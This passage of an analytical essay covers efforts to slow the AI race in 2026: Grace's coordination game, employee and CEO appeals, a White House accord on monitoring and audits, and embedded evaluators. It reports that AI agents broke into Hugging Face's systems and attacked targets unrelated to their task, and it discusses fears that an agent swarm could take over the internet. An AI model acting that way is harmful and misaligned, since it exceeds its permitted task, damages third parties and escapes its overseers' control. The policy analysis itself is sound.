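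Some defences, unlike Vitalik Buterin's air filters, also look like preparations for an attack. Rendall and colleagues mention the fear that AI could help one country build a missile defence that nothing gets through. That country could call the system purely defensive, but a rival would see that its nuclear weapons no longer deterred it.

Defensive acceleration is most open to the charge of feeding the race when it depends on having the best AI. A company that says it must stay ahead to find software flaws before criminals do is repeating the argument for benevolent pre-emption, with criminals as the threat instead of careless developers. The company may be right, but its competitors can say the same, which gives each of them another reason to train a stronger model.

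Spreading defensive tools through open-weight models, as Buterin suggests, makes the leader less frightening, but it also gives more developers a good starting point for building their own advanced AI. In a model of the race where enmity is set to 1 and no team's capability is known, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80%.

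## Can governments and rival developers be persuaded to slow down together?

A developer needs to stop its rivals by itself only if they and their governments won't agree to hold back. Before 2023, most people who worried about AGI assumed they wouldn't agree. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) argued that hardly anyone had examined this assumption.

Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, described a conversation she had heard for years. Some people wanted to build a godlike AI that would protect everyone from worse ones. They worked on it for a decade and a half, then gave up because it was too hard. When others suggested trying to stop people from building the dangerous AI, they replied that coordinating so many people was unrealistic. Grace thought it was a mistake to treat building the protective AI as a challenge and coordination as hopeless, when both were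 enormous tasks. She had no strong view on whether any particular way of slowing AI down was worth trying, but thought the first guess should be "probably".

### The objections Grace answered

Grace listed valuable technologies that people had held back, in reply to the common objection that nobody can do so. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries barely pursue human cloning or genetically modifying babies, even without an explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes.

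These examples show that caution is common, but most of them are easier cases than AI. A country that bans cloning doesn't have to fear that a neighbour will gain a military advantage by allowing it. Nuclear weapons, which are also on Grace's list, are a closer match. Many countries that could build them have chosen not to, but the great powers that built them first have kept them.

Grace pointed out that people can coordinate without a treaty signed by everyone and enforced by something like a world government, which is what people imagined coordination meant. The whole world coordinates on not eating sand, for example, because people know it is bad for them. If AGI would probably kill whoever builds it, spreading good information might achieve much of what a treaty would. This requires people to agree about the danger, and they don't. But even partial agreement can lead to local laws and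 social pressure, and she thought similar laws might develop in different countries without central organisation.

The objection she took most seriously was that a country that slows down will lose an arms race. She answered it with a simple game. Two players each have 10 units of wealth and can build an AI at a cost of 1. If only one builds it, that player takes everything the other has. If either player builds it, there is also a 50% chance that both lose everything. The expected results for one player are as follows.

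| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so both holding back is a stable outcome. If the chance of disaster were below 45%, each player would build regardless of what the other did, and if it were above 90%, neither would build.

The game is less encouraging than it first looks, because with a 50% chance of disaster, a player should hold back only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will too. Grace acknowledged that her numbers are invented, and she claimed only that it isn't obvious whether racing makes sense.

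She also tried a more detailed model in which players divide their effort between speed and safety. In one case, the rival puts everything into speed, an unaligned AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and half of a player's safety work also benefits the rival. The player still does best to work only on safety and let the rival win, because that work makes the rival's AGI much safer. The same effect appeared in the example of the ten projects, where most of the benefit of one project's success came from what it did for the other nine.

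Many people feared that asking for a slowdown would make enemies of AI researchers. Steven Byrnes predicted that researchers would come to see the safety community as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Grace answered that researchers don't want to destroy the world either. In a survey, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5–10%.

### What 1,386 employees asked for

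In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, Ilya Sutskever, who now runs his own company, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Byrnes's prediction looks wrong on this point, since many of the people he expected to be offended were asking for help.

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone can understand or control it, so society might need the option to buy time. But every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and the world lacks the means to slow down deliberately.

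They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This is a modest request, because they wanted a way to slow development but did not say when anyone should use it. They also didn't promise to do anything themselves if the government refused.

Some signatories added comments in a personal capacity. Sutskever wrote that such an effort works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps create common knowledge, and he wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

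Common knowledge matters here because a researcher who privately wants to slow down may think that researchers elsewhere don't. In Grace's game, a player should build if it is 50% sure that its rival will hold back, but not if it is 90% sure. A public list of names can raise that confidence only slightly, because it shows what people want, not what their employers will do.

### The appeals of September

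On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called "An Alien Mind". Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, report that he thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. He called racing forward at all costs absurd. OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models. But it had also released GPT-6 Astra three days before the essay, and on the day of the essay it announced that it had built an "automated research intern".

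Two days later Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, said he was leaving Anthropic because both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

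Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of development. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

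He proposed three steps.

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments have to support this, because some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

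Anthropic committed to the first step whatever the others did, but Amodei did not offer to slow down alone. He wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting the training of models, and he wanted a slowdown that would let the companies keep their commercial advantage and the United States keep its lead.

Murphy (2026) reported the same day that both rivals supported Amodei, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin adds that leaders at Google also agreed, and that all three responses came within 24 hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public because of safety concerns.

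| Who | What they asked for | Main condition | What they did without the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,386 employees (July) | Tools for slowing down | An international effort with US support | Nothing beyond signing |
| Pachocki of OpenAI | An end to racing at all costs | None stated as precisely as Amodei's | OpenAI had already paused part of its development |
| Amodei of Anthropic | Evaluators, then limits on speed | No loss of commercial advantage or of the American lead | Anthropic agreed to admit evaluators |
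| Altman of OpenAI | The same, in general terms | – | OpenAI postponed its sale of shares |

Connor Martin thinks the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. If such an assurance would be enough to make them slow down, they are instead in a trust dilemma, which is easier to escape. The companies' critics doubted that it would be enough.

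### Why many people weren't convinced

The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns. On 8 September, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already rejected a pause. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

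Grace had answered this argument four years earlier. If only China is keeping America from slowing down, then China is very well placed to reduce the risk, because it could propose that both slow down and expect America to accept. The same is true the other way round. Bessent made a prediction about China but gave no sign of having asked China about it.

Critics in China described the idea of pacing as a Cold War tactic. Amodei's conditions make this charge easy to believe. He wants America to coordinate with China on safety while denying it advanced chips, and to slow down without giving up its lead. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as an offer to make China's second place permanent. Amodei would reply that a lead allows America to slow down, but that argument gives China much less reason to accept the plan than it gives Americans.

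Some people suspected the companies of protecting their own position. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and boasting of a possible market worth $30 trillion. A company in the lead has the most to gain if everyone agrees to stay in their current positions. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggested a different commercial motive: spending billions on a race to build the largest models may not be the best sales pitch.

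Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, doubted that the companies would do what they said. He wrote that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

These suspicions are reasonable, but they can't explain everything. Coxon gave up his job, and more than a thousand of the July signatories are employees, many of whom presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. AI stocks did fall after Amodei's essay. Even if the motive were selfish, the proposal could still be right, but it would be more important that somebody other than the companies sets the limits and checks them.

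### What governments did next

On 29 September Trump and the heads or founders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump had ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the signatories agreed to four layers of control.

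- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevents them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor checks them too.
- A committee of independent board members oversees all of this and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties and sets no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as an instruction to press ahead and noted that OpenAI launched a long list of new products the same day. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

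Still, the rivals had now agreed in writing to outside checks and to regular meetings to set safety standards, which they had not done a year earlier. The accord also left open the possibility of turning its measures into law later. Its main weakness is that Amazon and all the Chinese developers didn't sign it and are free to ignore it.

Around a state visit in September, the White House also announced steps towards a hotline on which America and China can report AI incidents to each other. Amodei welcomed these steps in a note to his November essay. A hotline doesn't slow AI development, though it might keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

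Binding national rules have made little progress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes federal legislation as largely stalled, with Republicans following Trump's lead. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, after an election in which many voters were unhappy about AI. That could change the situation, although the president can veto what they pass.

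Some states have gone further. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027 ("New York RAISE Act", The Paypers, November 2026). These laws require companies to report what they are doing, but not to slow down.

### Did anyone slow down?

Anthropic slowed down by delaying the training of its next model and pausing general releases of frontier models in November. Other companies' releases show no comparable break. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the underlying pace rose in the months when Anthropic's leaders were asking for a slowdown.

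Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay, having earlier fallen briefly below their initial price of $83. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors judged the delay, especially since AI stocks had fallen in September, but it doesn't support the idea that a public company can't afford to pause for a few weeks.

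On 30 November Amodei turned his proposals into five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, admit embedded evaluators, wait before using a new model to build the next one, and slow down when safety requires it. He rejected stopping or pausing AI development altogether as unworkable and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

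The effect of the waiting period would depend on its length. Suppose a company builds a new model every ten weeks and makes no progress while it waits. The 14 days that Anthropic has adopted would reduce its output from 5.2 models a year to 4.3. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would reduce it to between 2.8 and 2.3. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited.

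Bores's warning about lobbying soon proved relevant. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) that in early December Amodei answered a critic who doubted that Anthropic would support strict rules. He admitted that Anthropic had been wrong to present its leaked draft of a federal law as a complete bill, and that the draft's clause on overriding state laws was too broad. He promised that Anthropic would support all five principles, with federal rules serving mainly as a minimum that states may exceed. The critics were right about the draft, and people can soon compare the promise with what Anthropic's lobbyists do, because Congress and the states will consider AI bills over the next few months.

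### Checking that others have slowed down

An agreement to slow down is of little use if companies can't tell whether their rivals are keeping it. In Grace's game, holding back makes sense for a company only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival will do the same. If it has three rivals, each with a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all three do is 73%, which is too low. If inspections raised each rival's chance to 95%, the chance that all three keep the agreement would be 86%, and holding back would make sense.

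Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether it is training a new model or running existing ones for customers. Somebody has to look inside, which is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about the pace of development. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

This part of his plan has advanced furthest. In "An update on independent evaluators", Anthropic (October 2026) announced that six METR employees had received such access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month after this unilateral step, Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI (November 2026), described similar agreements with METR and three other organisations in "Our first phase of embedded assessments". Each organisation works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can ask them to delay publication. The accord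 also calls for outside evaluators, so it may have contributed to OpenAI's move.

No speed limit exists, and the evaluators were not set up to enforce one. They also don't solve the problem between countries, because China is unlikely to let an American organisation work inside its AI companies, and America is unlikely to let a Chinese one into its own. The think tank IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement and to draw up joint guidelines for handling rapid AI progress. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the necessary technology together. These are still recommendations, and verification between the two countries has barely begun.

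Without China, an agreement among American companies could gain only limited time. The best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind in early December, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. His second step can't provide that much time without the third unless export controls lengthen the lead or Chinese developers depend on copying the leaders.

### Did the outsiders come in?

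Andrew Critch predicted in 2022 that a developer could show its AI's surprising abilities to influential outsiders, who would then help regulate AI. Yudkowsky had long expected that such help would not come. The events of 2026 don't fully support either view.

Critch was right that evidence would bring in people who hadn't acted before. Rival companies publicly agreed that they were going too fast, voters complained, and a president who disliked regulation felt the need to hold a signing ceremony, all without anyone having to attack a competitor's chips. This disproves the strong form of the premise behind a pivotal act, that nobody else will help at all.

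But the people who changed their minds most were insiders. The outsiders with the power to impose limits saw the same incidents and chose to let developers police themselves. Impressive abilities can also push governments the wrong way, because stronger AI makes them more afraid of a rival's lead as well as of an accident. Bessent concluded only that a rival's lead was to be feared. Critch assumed that the outsiders would be neutral, but a government that thinks it is in a race is not neutral.

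The lack of any binding limit supports Yudkowsky's pessimism more than the appeals themselves do. Even if Amodei's plan fully succeeded, it would fall short by Yudkowsky's standards, because it lets AI development continue, while MIRI wants it halted. If a single failure anywhere is enough to kill everyone, a slower race among the same developers mainly postpones the disaster, unless they use the time to solve alignment.

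Agreement is a real alternative to acting alone, but it is still unfinished. So far, developers have done something in between: individual companies have taken small steps at their own expense, which others have sometimes copied. This resembles Critch's pivotal process more than a treaty or a pivotal act, and it may be too slow. If Amodei's September estimate is right, a swarm of agents able to take over the internet could exist between March and September 2027. The new Congress meets in January, so it would have between two and eight months to pass a law, persuade or override the president, and put the law into effect.
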